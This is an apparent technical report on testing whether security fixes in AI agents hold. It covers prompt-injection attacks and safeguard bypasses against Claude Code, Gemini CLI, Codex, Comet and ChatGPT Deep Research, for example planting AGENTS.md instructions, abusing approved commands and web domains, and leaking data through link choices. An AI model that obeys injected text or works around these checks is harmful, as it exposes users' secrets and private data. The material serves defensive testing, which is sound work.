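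Test suites also need legitimate requests as controls, like the one in the label test. GitHub's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* gives a good example. OpenClaw had been accepting a conversation's ID as a sender's ID, which let everyone in the conversation run certain commands. The developers added one test to confirm that this no longer works and another to confirm that direct messages that legitimately depend on the old fallback still get through.

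Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a common test suite for a related problem, verifying that incoming requests really come from the messaging service. They argue that it would have exposed three flaws in the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio code before release. The Twilio flaw was an option that skipped verification, which the documentation called "less secure" rather than wrong. Anyone who took the expected result from that documentation would have written another test that approved the flaw.

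A shared suite can fail in the same way. Each adapter's author must declare which field holds the permanent ID, and if they name the wrong field, the adapter may pass every case. Someone else should compare that declaration with the service's documentation. This is still much less work than reviewing 15 separate checks.

### OWASP's shared format

OpenClaw's adapters all belong to one project, so one team could impose a suite on them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security tools and guidance, wants to make such tests portable between projects. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* describes a Python tool for this. (The word "harness" here has its older meaning, a program that runs tests.)

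Each of the tool's scenarios describes an abuse case, such as a document that tries to redirect the agent. Assertions state what must remain true, for example that the agent sends no data to an outside address. The tool also records a trace of each run so that a developer can see where a failure began. Its results are machine-readable, so a project can run the scenarios automatically after each change to a prompt, model, tool or integration.

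OWASP has deliberately prioritized a stable scenario format over benchmark-style scores. This suits regression testing because a total score can rise even when an old flaw returns, while a failed assertion shows which rule broke.

OWASP lists the tool as an Incubator project, the category for new work, and plans to spend the first year on a narrow core. The tool's description still uses the future tense for the test runner, scenario format and assertion engine, and it includes no results from a real agent. The first planned integrations cover agents reached through an API, a few agent frameworks, and systems that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

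A test of OpenClaw's sender checks that sends its request straight to the agent's API bypasses the messaging adapters, so it could pass on a release in which every adapter accepted messages from strangers. The project would have to write a test connection that starts at the adapter, as the shared suite does.

### Choosing what to run

None of the cases in the table requires a model. The suite has 90 tests, six for each of 15 adapters, and a project can practically run all of them after every change.

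Tests with a live model cost far more. Suppose a project has 100 such scenarios and runs each one 59 times to catch failures as rare as one in twenty. That makes 5,900 agent runs per release, or over 35,000 a week at OpenClaw's early pace of six releases a week.

One response is to run only the tests that a change is likely to affect. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose these tests when developers change the prompt or the model. They reason that a single failed test means little when outputs vary and that a total score hides which behaviour got worse, so they divide the suite into slices, groups of related tests on which the system mostly succeeds or mostly fails.

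CASPER first runs the whole suite on the old version and extracts measurements from the agent's logs. The researchers tried it on agents that repair software bugs. One measurement there is the share of the files changed in the accepted repair that the agent also changed. For another, CASPER numbers the stages of work in their usual order and averages the size of the agent's jump from one turn to the next. If reading the code is stage 1 and validating the repair is stage 4, an agent stuck on reading scores 0, one that advances a stage each turn scores 1, and one that alternates between reading and validating scores 3. Very low and very high scores can both be signs of trouble.

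A third measurement uses entropy, which is higher when an agent spreads its turns evenly over many stages. To measure how unusual a run was, CASPER subtracts the average entropy of successful runs from the run's entropy, then divides by the standard deviation for successful runs.

An evolutionary search then tries many ways of dividing the tests into slices and keeps those that do well at grouping tests with similar behaviour and consistent results. CASPER also trains a model to predict failure from the measurements. After a change, it runs a few representative tests from each slice on the new version and estimates how far their risk of failure has shifted. Developers then run as many slices as their budget allows, starting with those that show the largest shifts.

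In the experiment, CASPER's slices had substantially more consistent results than those from two standard clustering methods, and the tests within them were at least as similar to one another, or nearly so. Its ranking was more effective than random order at finding slices that had got worse, on every dataset and at every testing budget. But random order is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show whether CASPER would beat a simple method such as first running the tests that failed most recently.

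The method also suits quality testing better than security testing. It relies on a few tests to represent each slice, but a security flaw may affect only one member of a slice. If one adapter in 15 is faulty, a random sample of three will miss it 80% of the time. Sender checks should therefore all be run rather than sampled. CASPER makes more sense for expensive live tests, but even there its measurements would need replacing, because an attempted prompt injection has no accepted repair to compare against. Muse and colleagues acknowledge that other uses would need different measurements.

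### When the tests are public

An open-source project publishes its tests along with its code, and a shared format like OWASP's would spread them further. One objection is that developers will write fixes that pass the published cases and do little else. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because someone who works on a patch until the failing test passes has fitted it to that test.

The problem is manageable for sender checks. If the test generates new names and IDs on every run, the only practical way to pass is to follow the rule, at least on the paths the suite covers. The problem is more serious when the fix is in the model's training. If the suite contains 50 published attack texts and the developer trains the model to resist them, the attack success rate on the suite will fall, but a reworded attack may work as well as before.

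Testers can publish the rule and a few examples, keep other variants private, and replace the private ones from time to time. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the private tests, so this works best if someone other than the vendor holds them.

Secrecy would have done little to help OpenClaw. Anyone who read the code could see from the title of its Telegram test that the adapter accepted usernames. An attacker could have learned of the flaw this way, but so could a reviewer who read the test titles and asked whether each behaviour was safe.

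## Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex: three vendors' repairs compared

In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made very different repairs after Elad Meged of Novee Security reported flaws in their coding agents. Meged had tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex as they run unattended on GitHub, and he presented the work at the Black Hat conference on 5 August.

In such a setup, a workflow (a scripted job) starts when someone opens an issue, GitHub's term for a public bug report or request. The workflow passes the issue to the agent, which might label or answer it. Anyone with an account can open an issue, and nobody approves each action the agent takes. The runner, the machine that runs the job, often holds secrets such as the key for changing the repository. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, an attack of this kind on the coding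 tool Cline in February 2026 led to a stolen publishing key and a malicious release that stayed up for about eight hours.

Meged attacked the vendors' own repositories with the default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame users for misconfiguring the agents. Accounts of the talk describe attacks that worked but give no success rates, so they don't show how readily each model followed injected text. The accounts are better evidence about the harnesses and workflows, where all three vendors made their repairs.

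### Anthropic: closing one route at a time

The fullest account of the Claude Code findings is a set of talk notes, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. Anthropic's GitHub action, a ready-made workflow component, runs Claude Code in two modes. In agent mode, the workflow's author writes the prompt and chooses the tools. Tag mode starts when someone mentions Claude in an issue, and Anthropic's defaults determine what the agent may do without approval. Meged focused on tag mode.

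The defaults allowed a few version-control commands, and Claude Code ran each command through 23 checks for signs of a second command hidden inside it. These checks relied on dangerous commands containing suspicious characters. But one approved program had an ordinary option for starting another program, so Meged could run his own code and take the workflow's secrets. Anthropic then removed most commands from the defaults and left the agent with file tools restricted to the project's folder.

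That fix would work only if the action's settings determined which commands could run. But Claude Code had a built-in list of more than 40 commands that it treated as read-only and approved automatically. It confined only the commands on a second, shorter list to the project's folder. Any command on the first list but not the second could read files anywhere on the runner.

Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model (the attacks a product is meant to withstand) and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that a way to steal data would be interesting. Meged found one, using a feature that published the results of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic closed that channel but did not stop the agent from reading the files.

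The second fix depended on the agent having no other way to send the data out. But Claude Code's web-fetching tool automatically approved about 98 sites for looking up documentation, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered all of Hugging Face, including pages an attacker controls, and that the site's public download counts could reveal information about the agent's requests. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The second fix was still in place when Meged found this third route, so it was a bypassed fix.

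The advisory lists every version from 0.2.54 onwards as affected. None of the patches in this series introduced the flaw, and Anthropic could have found it by reviewing every way out of the runner after the first report.

Anthropic's reply about reading files makes some sense for a developer's laptop, where a coding agent has to read a lot and someone is usually watching, but much less for a runner that holds secrets and processes text from strangers. OSV rates CVE-2026-54316 as medium, at 6.0 out of 10, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* rates it as critical, at 9.1 under an older version of the same scale.

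### Google: changing the default

Google's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), appeared on 24 April and covers two flaws. The first was that when running unattended in headless mode, Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. When a workflow reviews outsiders' code, that folder contains their files, so their settings could make the runner execute commands. According to Novee's description in The Hacker News (2026), the commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started. The attack did not require prompt injection, because the harness itself acted on the settings.

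The second flaw did involve the model. Users could give Gemini CLI a list of permitted commands, but the tool ignored the details of that list in a mode that approves every tool call automatically, so permitting one harmless command in effect permitted them all. Google's own issue-sorting workflow used this mode. Google had also tried to hide the secrets from the agent by removing them from its process, but they remained readable in the process that had started it.

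Gemini CLI 0.39.1 loads a folder's settings only if the user has explicitly marked the folder as trusted, and it applies the command list in the automatic mode too. Google said it made the change to be consistent with interactive use and to give users control. It warned that the change would break some existing workflows.

Google's repair is broader than any of Anthropic's three because it also covers settings that no one has yet reported as dangerous. But it relies on users to make the trust decision well. According to the advisory, owners of workflows with trusted input should turn the trust setting on, and owners of workflows with untrusted input should harden them before doing the same. Someone who skips the hardening gets roughly the old behaviour back, even on a release the advisory lists as fixed. So a passing test on Google's package does not show that a particular workflow is safe.

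*TrustFall*, a report by the AI security testing company Adversa AI, covers Gemini CLI, Claude Code and two other agents. In all four, accepting the prompt to trust a folder immediately starts any tool servers that the project defines.

### OpenAI: changing the workflow

OpenAI used Codex to find duplicate issues in its own repository. The workflow had two steps that shared a folder. In the first step, Codex classified an issue under strict instructions and without tools. Ordinary code then checked the classification. In the second step, Codex used a key to the repository to apply a label.

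OpenAI had assumed that only the classification passed from one step to the next. But Codex also reads AGENTS.md at the start of every run and treats it as the project's instructions. Meged showed that the first step could write this file, so someone could use an issue to plant instructions for the second, more powerful step while the classification passed every check.

OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. It treated Codex's behaviour as intended and issued no CVE. This decision is defensible because projects want Codex to follow AGENTS.md, and the dangerous setup was in OpenAI's own workflow rather than in a package that others install. OpenAI does not always refuse CVEs for Codex. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) counts three separate ones in *클로드 코드·코덱스·커서 등 AI 에이전트 8건 결함, .git 설정으로 명령 몰래 실행*.

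The accounts differ on what else changed. According to the notes on the talk, OpenAI added AGENTS.md to a set of protected files. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports instead that OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input. Both may be true, but protection built into Codex would reach other users through an update, while documentation only helps people who read it and change their workflows. Underhill also reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

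### One weakness or several?

Claude Code's command checks had failed several times before Novee's findings became public. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, from August 2025, describes a list of safe commands that was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. In December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) reported errors in how Claude Code parsed commands. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) reported that combined commands could bypass the limits on writing files.

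The table sets these beside Novee's three rounds.

| Flaw | What the check or earlier fix assumed | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55284 | Commands on the safe list could not leak data | 1.0.4 |
| CVE-2025-66032 | The harness interpreted a command as the shell and the program would | 1.0.93 |
| CVE-2026-25723 | Checks on separate commands also covered their combination | 2.0.55 |
| Novee, first round | A dangerous command would contain suspicious characters | None given in accounts of the talk |
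| Novee, second round | The action's settings determined which commands could run | None given in accounts of the talk |
| CVE-2026-54316 | Every page on an approved site was safe to request | 2.1.163 |

In Meged's view, the flaws in all three products have the same form, in which one part of the harness labels something as safe and another part with more authority relies on the label. This pattern is useful to look for in a review, but it is too broad to settle whether the flaws are the same weakness, since it also describes OpenClaw's mislabelled system events and probably a large share of all access-control flaws. It is more practical to ask whether a single repair would have stopped several of these flaws.

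RyotaK, who found the December flaws, explains in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (2026) that Claude Code approved certain commands by default and used a blocklist to reject their dangerous options. The blocklist was incomplete, and in some cases the harness and the program interpreted the same option differently. Anthropic replaced it with an allowlist, which is usually sounder because it refuses anything the developers forget. Yet Novee's first round again relied on an option that starts another program, this time on a command that the GitHub action had approved separately. In both cases, the harness used a command's text to predict what the command would do.

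The web-fetching flaw is in different code, so a perfect command parser would not have prevented it. But like the August 2025 flaw, it let data leave the machine without the user's approval. A regression test that checked for this could have caught both flaws, provided it also covered the web tool.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how Claude Code could read a forbidden file through a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Four months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) described the same problem in almost the same terms. The problem clearly recurred, but the two descriptions don't show whether the first fix missed a path or a later change undid it.

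Claude Code had at least two separate weaknesses, one in interpreting commands and one in controlling where data could go. All three of Novee's attacks on it aimed to steal secrets from the runner, and they would have done much less damage if the job that reads strangers' text had held no valuable secrets. This is hard to achieve completely, because the agent needs some credential to pay for its model. Of the three repairs, OpenAI's comes closest, since it separates the step that reads the issue from the step that can change the repository.

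### A repair that users did not have

In April 2026, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reported another failure of the command checks, found after Claude Code's source code leaked. Users can give Claude Code deny rules, which name commands it must never run. When a command combined more than 50 smaller ones, Claude Code skipped these rules and asked the user for permission instead.

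Anthropic's developers added the limit because checking very long commands made the interface freeze. According to Adversa, they wrote in a code comment that legitimate commands do not have that many parts. A model that follows injected instructions can easily write a command with more parts, though the assumption may well hold for commands that people type.

The source code also contained a newer parser that checked the deny rules before applying any limit, but Anthropic had not enabled it in the public builds. SC Media, citing The Register, also reported that the repair existed internally but had not been released to the public. This is the last of the four outcomes set out at the start. A test of the new parser would have passed while every public installation still had the flaw.

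Adversa updated its report on 4 April to say that version 2.1.90 had "seemingly fixed" the problem, but it did not establish whether Anthropic had enabled the new parser or corrected the old one. This matters for later releases because, if both parsers remain in the program, a test has to cover whichever one is active.

Adversa's report overstates its case in places. Its title attributes the bypass to the tokens that security checks use, but Adversa describes checking deny rules as low-compute string matching, which needs no model. The report also calls the bypass silent, although in Adversa's demonstration Claude Code displayed a warning that the command had too many parts to check, with a prompt to confirm whether to proceed. The warning protects much less in an automated workflow, where nobody can answer the prompt and the system may approve the request by default.

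### Reading a rule and enforcing it

A harness can read a rule correctly at start-up and still not apply it when the agent acts. In Gemini CLI's automatic mode, the harness checked entries on the list of permitted commands when it registered them, but it did not check the commands the model later requested against that list. A test that loaded the settings and confirmed that they permitted only one command would have passed on the flawed version.

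A better test runs the harness and checks which commands it executes. The tester permits one harmless command and replaces the model with a stand-in that always requests the same two commands, the permitted one and one that is not permitted, for example a command that creates an empty file in a temporary folder. The test passes only if the permitted command succeeds and the file does not exist afterwards. The tester repeats this in every mode the agent offers, because Gemini CLI's flaw was specific to one mode.

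The permitted command is especially important here because Google warned that, after its fix, some workflows might "fail silently" until their owners updated the list of permitted tools. Such a workflow would block the forbidden command and appear secure, even though it could no longer do its job.

Deny rules need tests at the edges of any limit in the code. For Claude Code, the tests should place a forbidden but harmless command inside longer commands with 50 and 51 parts, and require a refusal each time. A test with a short command passes even on the flawed version, as Adversa's first trial did. A simpler test works for the two lists in Novee's second round. It fails if a command is on the list of automatic approvals but not on the list that confines commands to the project's folder.

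The advisory for the web-fetching flaw, CVE-2026-54316, notes that requests to Hugging Face bypassed the user's tool restrictions. A test for the flaw can forbid web access in those restrictions, have the stand-in request a page on an approved site, and fail if any request leaves the machine. This is more reliable than planting a fake secret on the runner and searching the outgoing traffic for it, which could miss the flaw if the agent encodes the data.

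### Flaws without a fixed version

Users normally learn from an advisory which release was the last affected, and can then check that a regression test fails on it. Without an advisory, a user whose test passes can't easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw or the test never worked.

OpenAI repaired its own workflow, so Codex users with a similar workflow have no release to install that would repair theirs. They have to copy OpenAI's design and test the result themselves. Underhill reports that Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code before assigning a CVE, which covers only the third round.

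The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes earlier cases in which Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid researchers for their reports but published no advisory. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and updated a page of security advice. In *TrustFall*, Adversa decided that the trust prompts were a convention shared by several products rather than one vendor's bug, and that reporting them vendor by vendor no longer made sense. Users still need to know which release changes the behaviour, whether or not it is classed as a bug.

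Some workflows specify an exact version so that an update cannot break them, and the people who run those workflows depend on advisories. Google's action normally installs the latest Gemini CLI, for example, but a workflow that specifies an old version keeps the flaw until someone changes it. Vendors can reasonably argue that most people update automatically. NVD reports that Anthropic forced everyone off Claude Code versions before 1.0.24, which protects users better than an advisory they might never read.

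Version information matters more than a CVE number. Google published its fixed versions in April, so users could test them at once. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-12537, did not appear until 24 June. It describes only the flaw in loading a folder's settings, so someone who wrote a regression test from it without following its link to Google's advisory would miss the ignored command list.

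Users also need to know which component a version number refers to, because updating one may not repair another. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's GitHub action could expose a workflow's secrets, and trackr.live gives the fix as version 2.1.128 of Claude Code itself. GMO Flatt Security found a separate flaw in the action, where agent mode lacked tag mode's check that a request came from a human account.

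When a vendor gives no fixed version, testers can sometimes find it themselves. They need a harmless test that fails on an old release and passes on a new one. They then test the release halfway between the two and keep halving the remaining range until they find the first release that passes. OSV lists about 130 releases of Claude Code as affected by CVE-2026-54316, and searching that many would take at most eight runs. The search could settle on the wrong version if a later release brought the flaw back, so the test should also run on every release after the apparent fix.

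## Comet and ChatGPT: fixes retested by outside researchers

Testers can search old releases for the first fixed one only if they can install those releases. Nobody outside OpenAI can run last year's ChatGPT. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, relies on a model that runs on a server. Both companies can change what runs on their servers without announcing it. Outside researchers have still retested fixes in both products by using them as a customer would and watching what the agent did.

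### Brave's retests of Comet

Brave makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, Leo, when its staff examined Comet for comparison. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked Comet to summarize a web page, it passed part of the page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request. In their demonstration, a stranger's comment on Reddit made the agent reveal enough information for the stranger to take over the user's Perplexity account.

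Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 27 July and made a first fix, but Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. After sending Perplexity more details, Brave tested again on 13 August and concluded that the flaw "appears to be patched". It published its findings on 20 August. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped "the kind of attack described here", so Brave reported the problem again and added an update to its post.

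Perplexity's head of communications replied, "This vulnerability is fixed," and said the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The two companies may not disagree, because Perplexity could have meant the attack that Brave demonstrated, while Brave's update concerned a wider class of attacks.

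Brave has a commercial interest in making Comet look unsafe, but it also published the favourable result of 13 August, and Perplexity accepted the original report. The update is the weakest part of Brave's evidence because it has no date and does not describe the test or give the number of runs.

### Why the verdict changed

At least four explanations fit Brave's timeline, and each would leave different evidence.

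| Explanation | What would have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fix | Perplexity protected some routes from a web page to the model but missed others | On the same day, the same attack works through one route and never through another |
| Variant | The fix stopped the original attack but not a reworded one | On the same route, the original fails in many runs while the reworded attack succeeds |
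| Chance | The attack still worked some of the time, but not in the runs on 13 August | Many runs of an identical test on one day give mixed results |
| Server change | Perplexity changed the model or server code after 13 August and weakened the fix | An identical test gives consistently different results before and after some date, with the same browser version |

Brave's phrase "kind of attack" suggests a variant or a partial fix. It is also plausible that the 13 August test missed the attack by chance. Brave does not say how many times it ran the test, and a handful of runs can easily miss an attack that works only some of the time.

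Brave could have narrowed down the possible explanations after 20 August by repeating the exact test from 13 August alongside the new one. If the old test had still found nothing over many runs, a variant or a partial fix would be likely. If the old attack had worked again, chance or a server change would be more likely. Outside researchers would need a series of tests on different days to tell chance from a server change, while Perplexity could check its own record of what it had changed and when.

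The type of fix also limits what outsiders can verify. Chaikin and Sahib's recommendations include that a browser keep page text separate from the user's request and always ask the user before sending an email. Anyone can see whether Comet asks before sending, but a tester who can't read the assembled context has to infer from the agent's behaviour whether Comet keeps page text separate.

### A block on local files

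A later Comet fix was easier to judge. On 22 October 2025, Zenity Labs, the research team of the AI agent security company Zenity, reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send their contents to a stranger. The team's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Perplexity rated the flaw critical and used code to block the agent's access to local files, instead of relying on the model to refuse.

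Zenity checked the first patch and found a way around it on 27 January 2026, according to VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that its demonstrated attack no longer worked. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a second bypass but does not date it. If Zenity found it after 13 February, the February patch could be bypassed too.

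In both cases, the block was in place but did not recognise an alternative way of writing a local file's address, so the fixes were bypassed. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the block is ordinary code, not a model's judgement. The rule to test is that the agent cannot read a local file, however its address is written. If the block applies to everything the agent does, a tester can ask Comet directly, as the user, to open a harmless test file. This removes prompt injection and most of the variation between runs from the test.

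### ChatGPT: ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads sources for several minutes, then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. On 18 June 2025, the security company Radware reported to OpenAI that a single email with hidden instructions could make the agent copy personal details from the inbox into a web address and open that address. Whoever ran the site at that address could then read the details in its logs. Radware named the flaw ShadowLeak.

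OpenAI already had a safeguard against a similar leak. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recounts that in early 2023 he reported a way to leak data from ChatGPT, and that in December OpenAI added a check on web addresses, which limited where images in ChatGPT's replies could come from. OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, and Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, found no comparable limit on the addresses that the new feature could open by itself.

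OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that ChatGPT could then open a web address only exactly as it had received it, and refused to add anything. The restriction was based on the assumption that private data could leave only if the agent wrote it into an address.

On 26 September, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak as resolved, Radware reported a way around the restriction. ChatGPT opened only unaltered links, as the restriction required, but its choice of which links to open could reveal private information. This was a bypassed fix, because the restriction still worked as designed.

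Radware also got around a second safeguard. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its Memory feature, which stores information between conversations, in any chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. But ChatGPT could still use Memory first and the connected service afterwards, which let Radware make the leak continue in later chats. A test that tried only the blocked order would have passed.

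OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December, 81 days after the report. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed the flaw.

### What OpenAI changed next

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains the broader safeguard behind ChatGPT's Safe Url check. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may automatically open an address the crawler has already seen, because it is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different site or shows the user a warning first. The post doesn't mention ZombieAgent,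 so it is unclear whether this is the change OpenAI made in December.

Checking the exact address is stricter than checking only the site. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but judged it insufficient, partly because a trusted site can redirect visitors to an untrusted one. Claude Code's automatic approval of Hugging Face had a related flaw, which was that attackers could publish pages on the approved site.

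Rehberger calls the safeguard a significant improvement but does not consider the problem solved. An agent can still reveal small amounts of information by choosing which of the pages already seen by the crawler to open. He says OpenAI's accompanying technical paper also acknowledges this limit. To reduce how much the agent could reveal, he suggests preventing it from opening the same address repeatedly in one session. He had not recently tested whether OpenAI already does this.

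In February 2026, OpenAI added an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT much further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research. OpenAI first offered it only to organisations, then began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that data could still leak, for example through connected apps, and that the setting does not affect network access in Codex.

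### Testing whether private data leaves

A regression test written from the ShadowLeak report might put an invented name in a test inbox and search the agent's web requests for it. That test would have passed after the August fix, which stopped one way of leaking data. It would also have kept passing while ZombieAgent worked, because no single request had to contain the name.

A better test uses two inboxes that are identical except for one invented detail. The tester gives the agent the same task and the same untrusted email in each, and records every web request it makes. If someone who saw only the requests could tell which inbox the agent had read, private information has leaked. Computer scientists use the term noninterference for when a secret has no effect on what an outsider can observe. An agent's requests vary between runs even when nothing leaks, so the tester has to compare many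 runs from each inbox.

This rule is too strict for ordinary use, because a user might want the agent to look up a company named in an email, and that search depends on private data. In its March 2026 post on designing agents, OpenAI sets the more practical standard that ChatGPT should not send potentially sensitive information silently or without appropriate safeguards. The test can therefore allow a request if the user has seen what it would send and approved it.

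Comparing requests can also miss a leak. Zenity reports that Atlas, OpenAI's browser, could be led to add an outsider to a private code repository. The agent's requests might be identical whatever code the repository contained, yet the outsider could then read all of it. A tester also needs to check who has access to the data after the agent finishes.

Lockdown Mode allows a simpler test. The tester asks ChatGPT to open a new page on a website the tester runs, and Lockdown Mode fails if the site receives even one live request. Repeating the test with the setting off provides a control.

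### Later tests of both products

Researchers have kept finding flaws in Comet and ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that two months after Perplexity's August fix, Brave found that text in screenshots could also carry instructions to Comet. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes several ways to steal private data from ChatGPT users, including at least one that bypassed a safety feature.

The browser security company LayerX tested Comet, Atlas and four other products with a web page that presented its harmful request as part of a game. All six exposed sensitive data, and LayerX reported this to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. Android Authority, citing LayerX, reports that OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without fixing Comet, and Anthropic's patch for its Claude browser extension failed.

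These tests used new attacks, so they don't show whether the earlier fixes still work. The screenshot attack might exploit a gap in Perplexity's August fix or an unrelated flaw. Testing whether a fix has lasted requires rerunning the old attack as well as trying new ones. Radware's ZombieAgent timeline ends with OpenAI's fix and lists no retest.

### What outsiders and vendors can know

Outside testers may not know which version they are testing. They can note the version of Comet installed on their computer, but that number does not identify the model or code on the server. OpenAI can record which model and server code handled each request, and can run an old attack against both the old and new code.

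Vendors also have much better logs. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory for businesses, points out that the data left from OpenAI's servers, not the customer's network, so the affected organisation had no traces to examine. Radware could see the requests that reached its test website, but a real victim would not have had that evidence. OpenAI now offers some business customers logs of app use and shared data, which should help them investigate, but these logs don't record the full context that the model read.

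Outside researchers can repeat a test as often as their accounts allow, but their results may be hard to compare with a vendor's. For example, OpenAI reported in its March post that an attack email worked half the time. That email matches one Radware published with its description of ShadowLeak. In its advisory, Radware reports that a simple version of the attack worked about half the time, but in its technical write-up it reports a 100% success rate for the final method, which the published email uses. OpenAI and Radware may have tested different versions of the agent, or OpenAI may have quoted a figure from an earlier version of the attack. Neither company gives the number of runs.

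A failed attack can also mislead an outside tester. The vendor might have blocked the tester's website without fixing the flaw, and every retest that used the site would then pass. The tester can move the test to a new site and, as the user, ask the agent to open a harmless page there. If the agent can't open that page, a failed attack from the new site is little evidence that the fix works.

Outsiders have the important advantage of testing what customers actually use. Rehberger found that OpenAI's early check on web addresses was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. He warns that the same could happen with the new safeguard if some of OpenAI's developers don't know about it.

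A vendor can also hire outsiders and give them more access, as Perplexity did before launching Comet, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The auditors showed that web pages could make the agent send a user's emails to a stranger. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps they found before launch and now uses their method in its ongoing testing. Brave's attack also used text on a web page to reach Gmail, but the published accounts don't show whether it bypassed one of those fixes or took a path the fixes didn't cover.

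The public may not learn of such audits for months, if at all. Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, and the MIT AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety practices, lists no third-party testing for Comet.

### What to put in a disclosure timeline

Radware's ZombieAgent timeline records its exchanges with OpenAI and the bug-bounty service Bugcrowd to the second. This shows how long the repair took but not whether it worked. Brave's timeline is more useful for judging the fix because it includes the retests and their results. Adding a few details to each retest would have made the changing verdict much easier to interpret. An entry might read, with invented figures:

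> The test ran on 13 August from 10:00 to 16:00 UTC, using Comet on Windows with a free account. The exact version was recorded. The original attack succeeded in 0 of 60 runs, and the reworded attack succeeded in 7 of 60. The agent opened the test website normally when the user asked.

This entry would show that the original attack had become rare or impossible while a variant still worked. Researchers can publish these numbers without the attack text and give the text to the vendor privately, so that both can rerun the test later.

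The vendor should add the date when the fix reached users, the products it covers and what it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's January post does the last well. It names one guarantee, that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through a web address, and lists several things the safeguard does not guarantee. A tester would therefore break this fix by getting private data into an address without a warning, not merely by getting a page to mislead ChatGPT.

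## x.js: rerunning published exploits on patched versions

Open-source packages are easier to retest than ChatGPT or Comet. Most releases of JavaScript packages stay on npm, the public registry that also distributes OpenClaw, so a tester can install the version that an advisory lists as fixed and run the original exploit on it. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, October 2026) did this for hundreds of packages. Its benchmark covers packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser.

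It includes four classes of flaw. In code injection, a package runs an outsider's text as part of a program, and in command injection, it passes that text to the operating system as a command. Path traversal lets an outsider reach files beyond the intended folder. Prototype pollution lets an outsider change a built-in object that other JavaScript objects inherit properties from. All four are ordinary code flaws that an attacker can exploit without a language model.

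### Four phases and a ban on cheating

Published exploits are hard to rerun automatically because they mix preparation with the attack, and many signal success by printing a line for a person to read. x.js therefore rewrites each exploit in four phases. The setup phase loads the package and prepares whatever the attack needs, such as a test file. The exploit phase passes the attacker's input to the package. The validate phase, which serves as the oracle, checks for the attack's effect, such as whether a marker file now exists. The cleanup phase restores the machine.

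Where nobody had published an exploit, the researchers had a language model write one from the advisory. A model asked for a working exploit may create the marker file itself, so the effect alone does not count as proof. x.js also marks the attacker's input and follows it through the running program. The input must travel from one of the package's public functions to a dangerous operation of the reported class, and that operation must produce the effect.

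x.js also bans the exploit and validate phases from using any ability that could produce the effect without the package. A command-injection test may not run commands of its own, for instance. Setup and cleanup may do so, because they stand in for the application around the package. Finally, x.js runs the validate phase once before the attack and rejects the test if it already succeeds.

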